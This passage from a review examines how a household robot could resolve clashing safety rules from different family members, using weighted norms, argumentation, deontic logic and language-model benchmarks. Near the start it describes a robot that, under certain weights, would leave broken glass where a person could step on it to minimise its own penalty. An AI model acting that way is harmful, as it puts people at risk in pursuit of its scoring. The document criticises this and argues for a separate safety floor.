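These choices are sensible given the weights, but the last one also depends on $\gamma$. If $\gamma$ were 0.995, a permanent mess would incur a penalty of 200 instead of 100, and the robot would vacuum up the glass. Few families would recognise that $\gamma$ affects whether the robot leaves broken glass on the floor. Kasenberg and Scheutz acknowledge that it is debatable whether future violations should count for less.

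The weights also let the robot trade a person's injury against other penalties. Suppose the robot can't give a warning and the person enters the room with probability $p$ at each step. Leaving the glass there forever then carries a total penalty of about $100(1+40{,}000p)$, which is less than 200 if $p$ is below one in 40,000. In a room that people rarely use, the robot would protect itself by leaving the glass where someone could step on it. The safety floor therefore has to stay outside the weighted sum.

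### The child and the caramel

Suppose the child is 1.2 m from the stove and will stay there for three steps. This is farther than the 0.9 m floor but within A's limit. The household has given the robot A's rule and a rule that the caramel must not burn. This example assigns them the invented weights $w_A$ and $w_P$. If the robot keeps stirring, it suspends A's rule for three steps. If it stops and leaves the pan on the heat, the caramel burns at once.

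| $w_A$ | $w_P$ | Cost of stirring on | Cost of leaving the pan on the heat | Cost of taking the pan off the heat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 29.7 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2.97 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 5 | 2.97 | 5 | 0 |

If stirring and leaving the pan were the only choices, the robot would let the caramel burn in the first two rows and keep stirring in the third. The child, the pan and both rules are the same in every row, so the difference comes only from the weights. The robot keeps stirring when burnt caramel counts for more than 2.97 times as much as one step inside A's limit.

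The wording of the formula also matters, even between versions that a parent would probably think meant the same thing. The table assumes that burning happens once. If the engineer instead writes the rule as "the caramel is never in a burnt state", the rule stays broken at every later step, and the penalty rises from $w_P$ to $100\,w_P$. With the weights in the first row, the robot would compare 29.7 with 100 and keep stirring beside the child.

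Taking the pan off the heat stops the cooking and keeps the caramel from burning. This satisfies both rules, so their weights make no difference. A robot should therefore look for such an action before it compares penalties, and the planner does this automatically because zero is the lowest possible penalty. However, it can find the action only if an engineer has included it in the robot's model, along with the probabilities of its outcomes. Kasenberg and Scheutz assume that the robot knows all these probabilities, which they say is rarely true in practice.

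An action with a cost of zero breaks none of the listed rules, but it can still be dangerous. For example, neither rule covers carrying hot caramel past a child. If the family added a rule about moving hot pans, lifting the pan might no longer have a cost of zero, and switching off an induction hob and leaving the pan in place might be better.

Each added rule makes planning harder because the robot can keep or suspend every norm at every step. Four norms give 16 combinations, and 20 give more than a million. Kasenberg and Scheutz say the method quickly becomes intractable for moderately large sets of norms. A family that let restrictions accumulate for a few years could easily reach that point.

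### Weighing reasons

In the weighted method, A's rule has the same weight whether the child is drawing at the table or running towards the stove, unless someone has written a separate rule for each case. In *Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction*, by Civit, Andriella and colleagues (2025), the robot weighs the reasons people give together with what it observes. Their method uses gradual argumentation, in which statements support or attack one another and each gets a final strength between 0 and 1.

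Each statement, or argument, begins with a base score $\tau$ between 0 and 1. The options that the robot must choose between are arguments too, and they all have the same base score so that none has a head start. Let $E$ be the total strength of an argument's supporters minus the total strength of its attackers. The final strength of the argument is

$$\sigma=\begin{cases}\tau+(1-\tau)\dfrac{E^{2}}{1+E^{2}} & \text{if } E>0,\\[2ex] \tau-\tau\,\dfrac{E^{2}}{1+E^{2}} & \text{if } E\le 0.\end{cases}$$

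An option with a base score of 0.5, a supporter of strength 0.6 and an attacker of strength 0.8 has $E=0.6-0.8=-0.2$. Then $E^2/(1+E^2)=0.04/1.04\approx0.038$, so the option's final strength is $0.5-0.5\times0.038\approx0.481$. Because $E$ is squared, a small difference between support and attack barely changes the option's strength. The robot still picks the strongest option, however small its lead.

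In the case study, a robot assesses frailty in older adults with physical tests and a questionnaire. If a test goes wrong, the caregiver and the care recipient may disagree about whether to repeat it. In one example, the caregiver wants to repeat the test because the robot sometimes measures badly and people should get a second chance. The care recipient is short of time, which is a reason not to repeat it. All three reasons have a base score of 0.5, so $E=0.5$ for repeating. Repeating has a strength of 0.6 and not repeating has a strength of 0.4, so the robot decides to repeat the test.

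Then the care recipient loses balance during a standing test. This observation supports another argument, that there is a risk of falling, and raises its strength to 0.6. The risk counts against repeating, so $E$ falls from 0.5 to $-0.1$. The strengths are now 0.495 for repeating and 0.505 for not repeating, so the robot changes its decision without retraining. At the stove, an observation that the child has started walking towards the pan could likewise change the relative strengths of A and C.

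In the other example, the roles are reversed. The caregiver has a packed schedule and opposes repeating, with a base score of 0.9, while the care recipient wants an accurate result, with a base score of 0.7. The robot decides against repeating. When some patients cancel, the caregiver lowers their score from 0.9 to 0.6, and the robot decides in favour. Because the caregiver supplied the score, the decision depended on their honesty about how busy the day was.

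Civit and colleagues then computed the outcome for every combination of active and inactive arguments, with all base scores at 0.5.

| Who wants to repeat the test | Combinations counted | Repeat | Don't repeat | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care recipient | all 128 | 1.6% | 92.2% | 6.2% |
| Care recipient | 4 without any fall-risk arguments | 25.0% | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| Caregiver | all 262,144 | 13.4% | 83.2% | 3.4% |
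| Caregiver | 8,192 without any fall-risk arguments | 39.2% | 49.5% | 11.3% |

The percentages count combinations of observations, not how often each would occur in a clinic, so they may make the robot seem more cautious than it would be in practice. Any one of four observations activates the fall-risk argument, so it is active in 120 of the 128 combinations, but most real patients may show none of these signs.

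As Civit and colleagues raised the base score of the fall-risk argument from 0 to 1, the robot chose to repeat less often, until it never did so when the risk was present. An engineer could use this score to set how cautious the robot is. But the score is not an absolute limit, since enough strong opposing reasons could still outweigh a fall risk.

No users took part in this evaluation. Healthcare professionals and care recipients had helped draw up the arguments in design sessions, but the researchers computed the results themselves. They say the method still needs testing in a real-world setting and in other tasks.

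A family would probably notice that the number of reasons counts as well as their quality. Suppose C gives three reasons for carrying on (dinner is late, the caramel is nearly done and the child enjoys watching), each with a base score of 0.5. A gives one reason for stopping, with the highest possible score of 1. Then $E=1.5-1=0.5$ for carrying on, and C wins by 0.6 to 0.4. Civit and colleagues suggest adding a layer that detects attempts to manipulate the outcome.

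A reason's influence also depends on where it is attached. In the case study with every argument active, a reason that directly supported or attacked an option changed the option's strength by 0.11 to 0.15, while a reason one step further back changed it by about 0.01. If A says "stop, the handle is loose", the robot might attach the loose handle directly to the option of stopping. If A says "the pan could tip, because the handle is loose", the robot might attach it to the risk of tipping instead, where it would have about a tenth of the influence on the option.

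### Deciding which rules to drop

A robot can also work out which instructions are still in force, rather than weighing the conflicting ones against each other. Deontic logic is the logic of what is obligatory, permitted or forbidden. In its standard form, two conflicting obligations imply that everything is obligatory, so a robot can't use it to choose between them. *A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts* (Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus, 2024) avoids this by using conclusions that hold only until a later statement defeats them.

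They start from how rules extend to related actions. Prohibitions pass down to more specific actions, so a ban on cooking vegetables also bans cooking peppers. Obligations pass up to more general actions, so a duty to wear a helmet is also a duty to wear head protection. Because obligations don't pass down, "make dinner" doesn't require the robot to fry something. It therefore doesn't conflict with "don't fry anything", and the robot can follow both rules by boiling pasta.

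Many designers of such systems give priority to the more specific rule. Olson and colleagues call this strategy a red herring. They prove that when it works regardless of the order of the statements, the two rules don't truly conflict. When rules do conflict, the later statement takes priority.

Giving the newer rule priority suits a person who changes their mind. Suppose A tells the robot on Monday never to cook when the child is within 1.5 m, and on Tuesday that it may warm milk while she is there. The robot treats the milk as an exception and keeps the ban for everything else. But if A repeats the general ban on Wednesday, the robot drops the exception, even if A just forgot to mention the milk.

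The calculus covers one speaker's norms, and Olson and colleagues leave merging different people's norms to future work. If the robot put everybody's statements into one record, C could lift A's limit on Tuesday just by speaking after A. The method would then be the latest-speaker rule, though nobody chose it.

In the master's dissertation *Policy-Adaptable Methods For Resolving Normative Conflicts Through Argumentation and Graph Colouring*, Joyce (2020) leaves the choice of precedence rule open. The method draws each norm as a point and joins two points with a line if their norms conflict. It then colours the points so that no two joined points share a colour, which means that all the norms of one colour can hold together. The program scores each colour by how often its norms take precedence over the norms they conflict with, for instance because they are more recent or come from someone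 with more authority, and keeps the highest-scoring colour. A refined version then adds back other norms that don't conflict with those already kept.

Colouring links unrelated disputes. Suppose A and C have conflicting rules about both the stove and the kitchen door, and the family wants A's stove rule and C's door rule to win. If the program happens to give both of A's rules one colour and both of C's rules another, each colour contains one winner and one loser. The program has to choose one colour, so it can't reach the result the family wants. It would have found that result immediately if it had swapped the colours of the two door rules.

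Joyce also describes a gentler alternative to dropping a norm, called curtailment, in which the robot ignores the weaker norm only while the stronger one applies. If A's limit ranks above the rule about burning, the robot would stop protecting the caramel while the child was within 1.5 m and resume afterwards. This is better than deleting the rule, but the robot would still have no reason to take the pan off the heat while the child was close. The weighted method keeps both rules active, so it can find an action that satisfies both.

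Joyce tested the versions without curtailment on 16 abstract norms with random conflicts, without a robot or people. They kept more norms than random dropping did, but fewer than an existing method that looks for the largest defensible set. The number of norms kept is a poor measure of safety, since a robot could drop one rule about hot oil and keep three about tidying. Joyce notes that the count ignores importance, and also measured how often the kept norms outranked the ones they conflicted with.

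### Giving the rules to an AI model as text

All of these methods need someone to turn a family's rules into formulas, scores or graphs. It would be much easier to write "don't cook when Mia is near the stove" and give the sentence to the AI model that plans the robot's actions. Many planners are now vision-language models, which take pictures and text as input and produce text. They are a type of foundation model, which developers train on broad data and then adapt to particular jobs.

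*RobotValues* (Han, Kim and Jo, 2026) tests how such models choose when human values conflict. The benchmark has 8,707 household scenes, kept from 16,000 candidates after checks, and 59,612 possible actions. In one scene, the hallway floor is wet and a woman is crouching against the wall in tears. The robot could clean up the water, which puts safety first, or comfort the woman.

The researchers based the scenes on profiles of real World Values Survey respondents in 64 countries. Five language models wrote the scenes, the possible actions and the reactions of the people affected. A model then used those reactions to identify which value each action put first, and an image generator drew what the robot would see. Another model filtered out poor cases, and one researcher spent about 30 hours checking the remaining pictures by hand. All the scenes and reactions are therefore synthetic, and no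 household members took part.

Han and colleagues tested ten openly available models that robotics researchers use. Without instructions about values, the models tended to favour safety and accommodating people's routines, and undervalued privacy. The researchers then told each model which value to put first. The models picked a suitable action in 65 to 80% of cases when that value supported the action they had already chosen, but in only 13 to 25% when it went against that action.

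Six of the ten models did worse on the conflicting cases than random choice, which would have succeeded in about 20% of them. The instructions still had some effect, because a model that stuck to its default would have scored close to zero, but the models often switched to another wrong action. Failing to understand the actions was only part of the problem, since even when a model could correctly identify which value an action served, it followed a conflicting instruction in 16 to 29% of cases.

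A family's written rule may work best when the robot would have behaved that way anyway. A's limit at the stove agrees with the models' preference for safety, so a robot might respect it even if it weren't written down. A rule such as "don't go into the bathroom when someone is in there, even to clean up a spill" requires the model to put privacy ahead of its usual preference. A family that tested only its stove rule would overestimate how well the robot followed instructions. To test a written rule properly, someone has to find a situation in which the robot would break it without the instruction.

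The benchmark only approximates household rules, because its instructions name a value to prioritise, such as privacy, while a family would usually name a particular action or place. More specific descriptions of the value helped all ten models, but the best still followed only 31% of conflicting instructions. Most of the models were small, and Han and colleagues did not test closed general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Gemini, which may follow instructions better.

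Further training can help a robot handle conflicting instructions. After the researchers trained one of the small models on part of the benchmark, its success with such instructions rose from 18% to 78% on scenes it had not seen, though these came from the same generator as the training scenes. On a separate test of text responses without robots, where the model had to pick the response that expressed a given value, its accuracy rose only from 48% to 53.5%. A manufacturer could train a robot to take household rules more seriously, but would have to check that the training also works for rules and rooms unlike those in the data.

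When a rule contains a measurable limit, a safety filter can enforce it regardless of which action the model outputs. Rules about privacy and courtesy are harder to enforce this way, because the filter would need to recognise when someone would mind.

### What a household would have to supply

A manufacturer could provide much of what these methods need, and a family could provide some of the rest, but each method also needs something that neither could easily supply.

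| Method | From the family | From the manufacturer | Hard for either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted norms | rules in ordinary words | formulas, $\gamma$, and a model of what may happen next | the weights |
| Gradual argumentation | reasons | links between reasons, and ways to observe the situation | the base scores |
| Deontic calculus | instructions, with the time of each | a catalogue of which actions are kinds of which others | a way to merge several people's norms |
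| Conflict graph | rules, and who gave each one | a way to detect which rules conflict | a ranking that covers every conflict |
| Text for an AI model | sentences | the model and the safety filter | evidence that a rule overrides the model's defaults |

Civit and colleagues avoided part of the difficulty by preparing a list of arguments and asking the caregiver and care recipient to tick the ones they agreed with. That is practical for a single medical assessment, but a family would need a new list for almost every dispute. The researchers expect that a fully autonomous robot would have to extract arguments from what people say, perhaps with a language model. The robot might then weigh a reason it had misunderstood.

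The hardest part is setting the weights, which Kasenberg and Scheutz's method requires in advance. Few parents could say how many burnt dinners are as bad as ten seconds with the child inside A's limit, and A might reasonably answer that no number would be enough. No finite weight can express that, so A's limit would need strict priority over everything below it, an alternative that Kasenberg and Scheutz mention. But then even a tiny chance that the child would dart in before the robot could stop would be enough reason never to light the stove.

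Numbers from different people are also hard to combine. If A scores rules out of 1,000 and C scores them out of 10, adding the scores gives A nearly all the influence. Putting both on the same scale means deciding that their concerns matter equally, which is again a precedence rule. Civit and colleagues consider giving caregivers' health-related arguments higher base scores because those arguments may be better grounded, but warn that this could favour caregivers at the expense of the care recipient's autonomy.

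A robot rarely needs exact weights. In the caramel example, the decision depends only on whether the ratio of the weights is above or below 2.97, and the robot needs no weights at all if it can safely take the pan off the heat. It could compute such break-even points in advance and ask the family only about the ones that matter. A wouldn't have to invent a number, but this wouldn't settle the dispute, because C might give the opposite answer.

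## How should a household's rules be questioned and changed?

When A and C give opposite answers, the robot can keep to the stricter limit for now, tell them which rules conflict, ask whoever is able to answer, and record what the answer covers. It can't resolve the disagreement by calculation. The evidence on how to do this is indirect, coming from a study in which people taught a robot one at a time, tests on staged scenes and synthetic dialogues, and research in homes on reminders and privacy.

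### Stop first, then ask

Suppose the robot is frying while C minds the four-year-old, Mia, who comes within 0.8 m of the stove. C's limit of 0.5 m allows this, but A's 1.5 m and B's 1.0 m don't. Assume for this example that the manufacturer's floor is 0.5 m, so that the household decides what happens at 0.8 m. (Under the 0.9 m floor used earlier, the robot would stay stopped whatever C said.)

The robot should make the pan safe before it speaks, because a child walking at one metre per second could reach the stove before C had heard the question. Then it can say, "I've stopped because Mia is 80 cm from the pan. One rule here requires 1.5 m and another requires half a metre."

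*LUDIUS* has a similar rule for unclear instructions. The robot may make one low-risk, reversible attempt, but it has to ask before doing anything hard to undo. Stopping is reversible here, since the worst result is a late dinner. A robot also fails these tests if it asks and then doesn't act on the answer.

Whom to ask depends on the question. C can see the pan and the child, so C should answer questions about them. A question about changing the household's limit should go to someone allowed to loosen it, and it can wait until after dinner. Current AI models don't always look for the right person. In the safety tests in *LUDIUS*, their most common failure was tackling an emergency beyond the robot's abilities without fetching a responsible adult who was at home.

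### "It's fine, carry on"

C replies, "It's fine, carry on." This could mean at least six things, and each calls for a different record.

| What C may mean | Question that would settle it | What the robot should record |
|---|---|---|
| The pan is cold, or a gate keeps Mia away from it. | "Is the pan cold?" | A correction to its picture of the kitchen. Nobody's limit changes. |
| C hasn't noticed where Mia is. | "Did you see that Mia is by the stove?" | Nothing, if C takes it back. |
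| C was talking to someone else, or meant the chopping. | "Shall I turn the burner back on?" | Nothing about limits. |
| C is holding Mia's hand. | "Is it fine only while you're holding her?" | An exception for this occasion, which ends when C lets go. |
| C thinks half a metre is always enough. | "Would you say so from across the room?" | C's personal limit. A's and B's stay as they are. |
| The family has agreed on a new limit. | "Have A and B agreed to this?" | A new household rule, once someone who may loosen the limit confirms it. |

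Someone holding a four-year-old probably won't want to answer six questions, but a single open question would separate most of these readings: "Mia is 80 cm from a hot pan. What makes it fine?" It includes the two facts that C may have missed, and the likely replies ("oh, I didn't see her", "I've got her hand", "she always stands there") correspond to different rows. If the reply doesn't make clear how long the permission should last, the robot can add, "Just for now, or from now on?"

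The robot can understand C without having to obey C. If the pan is cold, the rule about hot pans doesn't apply, and the robot can continue with anything that doesn't need heat. If C is holding Mia's hand, C is asking for an exception to A's limit, and whether C may grant one depends on the household's precedence rule.

### How far does an answer reach?

The robot could record C's answer as applying to this person, this home, this child or this occasion. Families already think in similar terms about simpler instructions. In *Designing Robots for Families*, Xu, Michaelis and colleagues (2026) worked with ten families to plan reminders from a mobile robot, such as telling children to brush their teeth. The plans specified a range of times, one or more places, the people concerned and what was happening. A safety correction needs these four details, as well as who gave it and why. For example,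 the robot might record that C allows cooking with Mia at 0.8 m, at this stove, while C holds Mia's hand, until tonight's dinner is ready.

*LUDIUS* likewise limits permission to what the person allowed. If a resident hints that the robot may clear away one cup, it may take only that cup. The benchmark also requires at least two observations for a routine, so a robot fails if it treats something it saw once as a habit.

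The robot has to ask more questions when each answer has a narrower scope. Suppose Mia comes close to the stove six times during each of five dinners in one week. The robot would ask 30 questions that week if every answer covered one approach, five if an answer lasted for the evening, and one if it lasted for good. Letting the answer last for the evening saves 25 questions. Making it permanent saves only four more that week, and the answer would still apply next time, when C might not be holding Mia's hand.

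### Telling people which rules clash

A robot can only report a clash that it detects. Koay, Webster and colleagues (2021) tested a program that checks for clashes while someone is teaching a robot (*Use and usability of software verification methods to detect behaviour interference*). The study took place in an ordinary British house with more than 60 added sensors and a Care-O-bot 3, a mobile robot with an arm and a tray.

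Twenty people aged 26 to 69 took part, one at a time. Each played a newly hired technician setting up the robot for "Ethel", a fictional older resident, by choosing actions and triggers on a laptop. One task was to send the robot to the kitchen with its tray raised whenever the kettle was on. A later task used the same trigger, but the robot had to ask whether Ethel was making tea and then go to the sofa. The two behaviours had equal priority, so the robot might run either one when the kettle went on.

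Let $P(b)$ be the set of conditions that must all hold before behaviour $b$ can run. Koay and colleagues say that $b_1$ interferes with $b_2$ if

$$P(b_1)\subseteq P(b_2)$$

and the two have equal priority. Whenever $b_2$ could run, $b_1$ could run instead. If $b_1$ has the higher priority, it overrides $b_2$, which then never runs. The program checks for such cases in less than a second. It shows the person both behaviours and the conditions they share, and the person can amend or delete a behaviour or ignore the warning. The researchers had used model checkers before, which search through the situations a system can reach, but judged the output too hard to explain to users.

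All 20 participants did one part of the teaching with the checker on and another with it off, and half had it on first. With the checker on, 15 said the system probably or definitely helped them resolve inconsistencies in their instructions, compared with nine when it was off. Nineteen said the same about understanding how behaviours can interfere, compared with 14 when it was off. Both differences in ratings were statistically significant. General usability hardly changed, scoring 80.1 out of 100 with the checker and 78.4 without.

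Technical background had no significant effect, which is encouraging for families, but only eight participants had ever programmed a robot, so the study could easily have missed a difference. The results are also participants' own ratings and don't measure how well anyone resolved a clash.

Each person taught the robot alone, so participants never had to defend a rule to someone else and could delete an earlier behaviour without offending anyone. In a family, the same screen might let C delete A's limit. A household version would need to show who set each rule and who is allowed to change it.

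The checker would also miss the clash at the stove, because neither rule's condition contains the other. A's rule applies when Mia is within 1.5 m, and C's permission applies when she is at least 0.5 m away, so both apply at 0.8 m. The study's own tasks had a similar gap. One sent the robot to the kitchen when the kettle was on, another sent it to the sofa when Ethel sat there, and the definitions don't cover both happening at once. Koay and colleagues call their analysis partial and suggest better reasoning about space and time as future work. Overlaps between numerical limits are easy to find, because the robot only has to work out the distances at which both rules apply.

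### Predicting the answer

A robot could ask less often if it already knew what people would say. *COMMET* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for tasks that other people disrupt. It covers four kinds of conflict: a missing object, a space occupied by someone else, something in the wrong state (such as a closed door), and another person trying to interact with the robot.

The user first looks at 20 scenes, picks a response to each and rates its urgency on a three-level scale. If another person interrupts, the possible responses are to ignore them, pause and talk, switch to the new person or task, or inform the user and wait. When a real conflict comes up, the AI model GPT-4o reads the user's earlier choices for that kind of conflict and predicts which response the user would want.

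To detect conflicts, the system compares what it sees and hears with stored examples. If nothing matches well, it uses a small AI model that the researchers trained. They collected 1,759 examples by having a person act out the robot's part, and set aside 224 for testing. The best version classified 87.26% of test cases correctly, compared with 73.58% for GPT-4o. In cases where there really was a conflict, the figures were 77.17% and 50%. The stored examples did not change the trained model's accuracy, but they reduced the average time per check from 2.0 to 1.8 seconds.

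Those figures concern noticing a conflict. Li and colleagues report no accuracy for predicting what the user wants, though they built an interface in which users can rate those predictions.

Even accurate predictions would be about only one user. The system treats other people as possible disturbances, so if A started the cooking and usually chooses to ignore interruptions, it might predict that A would want it to ignore C's "stop". The system is also too slow for an emergency, since a child can cover 1.8 m in the time one check takes. The robot should therefore obey a "stop" before it consults any prediction. Prediction is better suited to the researchers' example, in which the robot needs to put an apple in the sink while someone is washing their hands there.

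### Exceptions that leave the old rule in place

If C's answer was a genuine exception and the robot overwrites A's rule with it, the rule will be missing when the exception ends. SocialBot, a chat agent described in *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus, 2026), avoids this by storing each statement with its time and working out which statements are in force whenever it needs to act.

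In their example, Karli tells the agent not to share her medical records. After she marries, she lets it tell her husband about her prescriptions. As in the same researchers' earlier calculus, this newer permission is an exception to the ban until Karli repeats the ban.

In two other cases the ban takes precedence regardless of order, which is a sensible bias for a home robot. The first is when a narrow ban conflicts with a broader permission. The second is when a ban and a permission only partly overlap, and there the ban applies only where they overlap. Suppose A has said both "you may clear the table" and "don't carry hot pans past Mia". The robot may take the cups but must leave a hot pan where it is if Mia is in the way, whichever A said last.

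SocialBot also treats anything nobody has permitted as forbidden. This suits medical records, but a kitchen robot following it would need permission for every small movement. For ordinary actions, the paper gives a second version of the rules that permits whatever nobody has forbidden.

The researchers tested SocialBot on 1,536 synthetic dialogues about sharing people's likes and dislikes. In one, Plato says not to share his preferences about drinks with Socrates, then says his preferences about juice may be shared. When Socrates asks what Plato likes, the right reply is "I can't say," because the ban covers Socrates. SocialBot answered correctly in all 1,536 dialogues. This is good evidence that it follows its own rules, but the dialogues used a limited range of sentences and only one kind of action. SocialBot, too, handles only one person's norms at a time, so it couldn't weigh A's rule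 against C's.

How an engineer writes down a rule can also affect safety. The calculus separates an action from the circumstances in which a norm applies, and compares only the actions to determine which norm is broader. Suppose A says "don't fry while Mia is at the stove" and a week later says "you may fry". If the engineer recorded Mia's presence as a circumstance, both norms concern frying, so the newer one overrides the older and the robot may fry beside her. If the engineer instead recorded the forbidden action as "frying beside Mia", the ban is narrower than the permission and stays in force. A presumably expects the ban to hold either way.

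### When the household changes

Mia will outgrow A's limit, but a robot that learns from demonstrations may be slow to adjust. Suppose A's nine old demonstrations average 1.5 m and, three years later, A lets the robot cook with Mia 0.5 m away. A plain average of all ten is 1.4 m. If every demonstration loses half its weight each year, the average is 1.03 m, but that would also weaken a rule about the medicine cabinet that nobody has needed to demonstrate lately.

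It seems better to review the limit at a set time, such as when Mia starts school. The review may also tighten the limit, because a growing child can reach farther before she has learned to be careful. The robot should also track which child each permission covers. Letting Mia stir the soup at seven does not mean her two-year-old brother may stir it too.

When a carer leaves, the permissions the carer gave should end at once, since nobody is left to answer for them. The carer's restrictions should stay until a parent has reviewed them. The robot can keep facts the carer noticed, such as that Mia can open the safety gate, and delete the carer's voice and demonstrations.

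Changing a rule is useless if the robot doesn't follow the new one. *LUDIUS* took 11 episodes about a family's customs and reversed the rules, for instance so that children were served before their elders. Seven leading AI models together passed 57 of the original tests, and passed 56 of those again after the reversal. The models can evidently follow a changed rule when they are given it, but serving order is much less dangerous than hot oil, so the result may not hold for safety rules.

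### What asking costs

A robot's questions interrupt people, as its reminders do. After their planning sessions, Xu, Michaelis and colleagues left a reminder robot with eight of the families for four days. Some families had wanted to limit how often it could repeat a reminder and how many it could give in a day. Most families found the robot helpful, particularly as a neutral communicator that took over some of the nagging, but interviews also revealed tensions over timing, authority and family dynamics. A robot that questions adults about their safety rules would probably cause more friction than one that tells children to brush their teeth.

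A robot's question can also expose what someone did. If the robot asks A, "C let Mia stand 80 cm from the pan yesterday. Is that all right?", it has told A what C did. Leaving out C's name helps little, because A knows who was at home. Bell, Kwesi and colleagues (2025), in *Is it always watching?*, interviewed 19 Americans about an imagined household robot, and about half worried that a shared robot would leak their data to its other users. *Privacy threats in intimate relationships* (2020) warns that designers often treat a household as one unit for sharing information, and that whoever pays for a shared account can often see everyone's data. If B bought the robot, B shouldn't automatically get a log of how A and C look after Mia.

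The robot can often ask about the rule without mentioning what happened: "Should I ever cook with Mia closer than a metre?" But parents have a strong claim to know if their child was nearly burned, even if the person in charge would rather not tell them. *LUDIUS* similarly holds that the robot should keep a resident's surprise party secret without lying, and needn't reveal that someone privately disliked a cake, but must disclose facts that matter for safety or health, such as an allergy. A family could agree in advance that the robot reports injuries and near misses to the parents, and everyone who looks after the child should know this before they start.

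To keep to such an agreement, the robot must track who knows what, which is hard for current models. Across six models in *LUDIUS*, the average pass rate was 87.4% for remembering facts about people but 66.1% for reasoning about what each person knows or believes. A robot might remember that C let Mia come close but wrongly assume that A already knows.

The robot shouldn't repeat some information, even if it understands it. Wright, Collins and Cameron (2022), in *When Robots Interact with Groups, Where Does the Trust Reside?*, imagine a workplace robot that overhears colleagues discussing a union and has to decide whether to tell the company. At home, the robot may hear C complain to a friend that A is overprotective. The complaint is irrelevant to where Mia is standing, and repeating it could start a quarrel.

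The robot may still be drawn into a quarrel. If it tells C, "A doesn't allow that," C may feel that it has taken A's side, and A may start using it to deliver reprimands. The robot could instead say, "These two limits conflict, and I'm keeping to the stricter one until you've both decided," which explains why it stopped without making it A's messenger.

There is little evidence on whether a robot should go further and mediate. *What Could a Social Mediator Robot Do?* (2023) derives possible roles from video clips of people interacting, not from a trial with a robot. *Exploring Socially Assistive Peer Mediation Robots for Teaching Conflict Resolution* (2026) had 12 schoolchildren practise conflict resolution through role-play, six with robots and six with only a tablet. In *Designing Robots to Support Parent-Child Connections*, Xu, Cagiltay and colleagues (2026) studied robots that help parents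 and children communicate, with six families at home and 20 in a laboratory. They found tensions over initiative, timing and privacy. No published study appears to have had a robot report a disagreement about safety to the members of one household. Nobody yet knows whether A and C would welcome such a report or switch the robot off.
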